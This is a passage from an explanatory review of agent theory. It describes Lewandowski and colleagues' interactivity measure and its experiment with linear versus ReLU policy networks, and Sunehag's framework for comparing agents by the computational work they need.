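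Here $b_{\text{future}}$ is the agent's input and output over the next $T$ steps, $b_{\text{past}}$ is its input and output so far, and $K$ is the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence, with or without the past as input. The value is near zero if the agent always does the same thing, because both terms are small, and also if it acts at random, because both terms are large. Interactivity is high when future behaviour is complex but predictable from the past.

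The paper proves that an agent's highest possible interactivity is at most its capacity, plus a constant, and at least a fixed fraction of its capacity, minus a constant. More capacity therefore allows more interactivity, however much capacity the agent already has.

It also proves that an agent seeking interactivity does worse if it stops learning, but in the proof, any change in a finite automaton's internal state counts as learning. An agent that endlessly repeats a stored block of 1,000 random bits has an interactivity of nearly 1,000 bits over the length of a block, because the block is complex but a very short program can copy it from the past. The agent changes state at every step to keep its place in the block, but it learns nothing new about its world.

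No program can compute $K$ in general, so the experiment used prediction errors instead. The agent had no outside environment and observed only its own last action, a list of 1,000 numbers. A neural network, the policy, computed each action from the previous one, and a linear predictor learned to forecast future actions. At every step, the policy planned ten actions ahead. One copy of the predictor stayed frozen over those ten actions while another kept learning. The policy's score was the frozen copy's total squared error minus the learning copy's, so the policy scored highest when its actions were hard to predict at first but easy to learn.

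Lewandowski and colleagues compared two kinds of policy network, each with at most four layers. One was a deep linear network, in which every layer is a linear function. The other used ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and let the network represent much more complicated functions. The ReLU network's score collapsed, and its actions had no predictable structure. The linear network kept its score up by producing a slowly changing wave. Adding width to it helped slightly, while adding depth helped a great deal.

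The ReLU network's greater expressive power therefore gave it no advantage here. But the paper acknowledges that unstable training may explain part of the difference, since training through ten planned steps of a four-layer network is like training a network with 40 layers. The experiment tests whether a network can keep learning from its own behaviour, but not how well it would predict a larger world. The environment in this theory is universal, but the agent is a finite automaton with no guarantee that it will predict its surroundings or earn reward.

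### Agents with a budget of work

In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) compares agents by how much they can achieve with a given amount of computation, which he calls work. An agent's grasp of a task is the set of performance levels it can reach within each limit on work, given a fixed amount of outside help. An agent with low grasp may still succeed, but only by "grind", using a lot of work.

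Help and work can replace each other. Suppose a system has to find a secret string of $n$ bits by testing candidates in order, and receives the first $\lambda$ bits as a hint. If the secret is the last candidate on the list, the search takes

$$2^{\,n-\lambda}$$

tests. For $n = 30$, that is about a billion tests without a hint and about a million with a 10-bit hint. Each bit of the hint halves the work, at least for this method of searching.

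A shortcut can save work without any hint. Sunehag's example is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, each cell becomes 1 if it differed from its right-hand neighbour, and 0 otherwise. Simulating one cell's state after 1,024 steps takes 524,800 updates. But when the number of steps is a power of two, the intermediate cells cancel out, and the answer depends only on whether two of the original cells differed. A program that uses this shortcut only has to scan past about 1,000 cells to compare them.

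A work-bounded agent has a fixed machine and a memory that can hold programs, data and unfinished calculations. Everything it does counts as work, including reading its observations, updating its beliefs and deciding what to calculate. AIXI's definition doesn't count this work, so it also leaves out the work an agent can save by storing a result and reusing it. Suppose a table of chess endgames takes $10^{12}$ steps to build and saves $10^9$ steps per game. Building it reduces total work only if the agent will play more than 1,000 games.

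Sunehag gives a finite procedure for finding programs worth keeping. It tries every program up to a chosen length on a set of training tasks. Each program takes turns with an exhaustive search for the answer, so every run ends even if the program never halts. The procedure keeps the program that needs the least total work, or only the exhaustive search if no program improves on it. The result never takes more work on the training tasks than exhaustive search alone.

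With a limit of 30 bits, the procedure has to try about two billion programs. This is the same exponential factor as AIXItl's, but the agent runs the search once instead of in every cycle. The guarantee is also narrower than AIXItl's because it covers only the training tasks, so the chosen program may save no work on any later task.

Sunehag measures description length with a universal machine, but the systems he compares needn't be universal. His framework doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn an unknown world. He also proves a result much like the diagonal argument. For any given system, one can fix in advance a test with infinitely many levels, each of which takes the system more work than a chosen limit. The limits can rise as fast as any computable sequence. Yet a short program can produce an acceptable answer at every level, given only the level's number and enough time.
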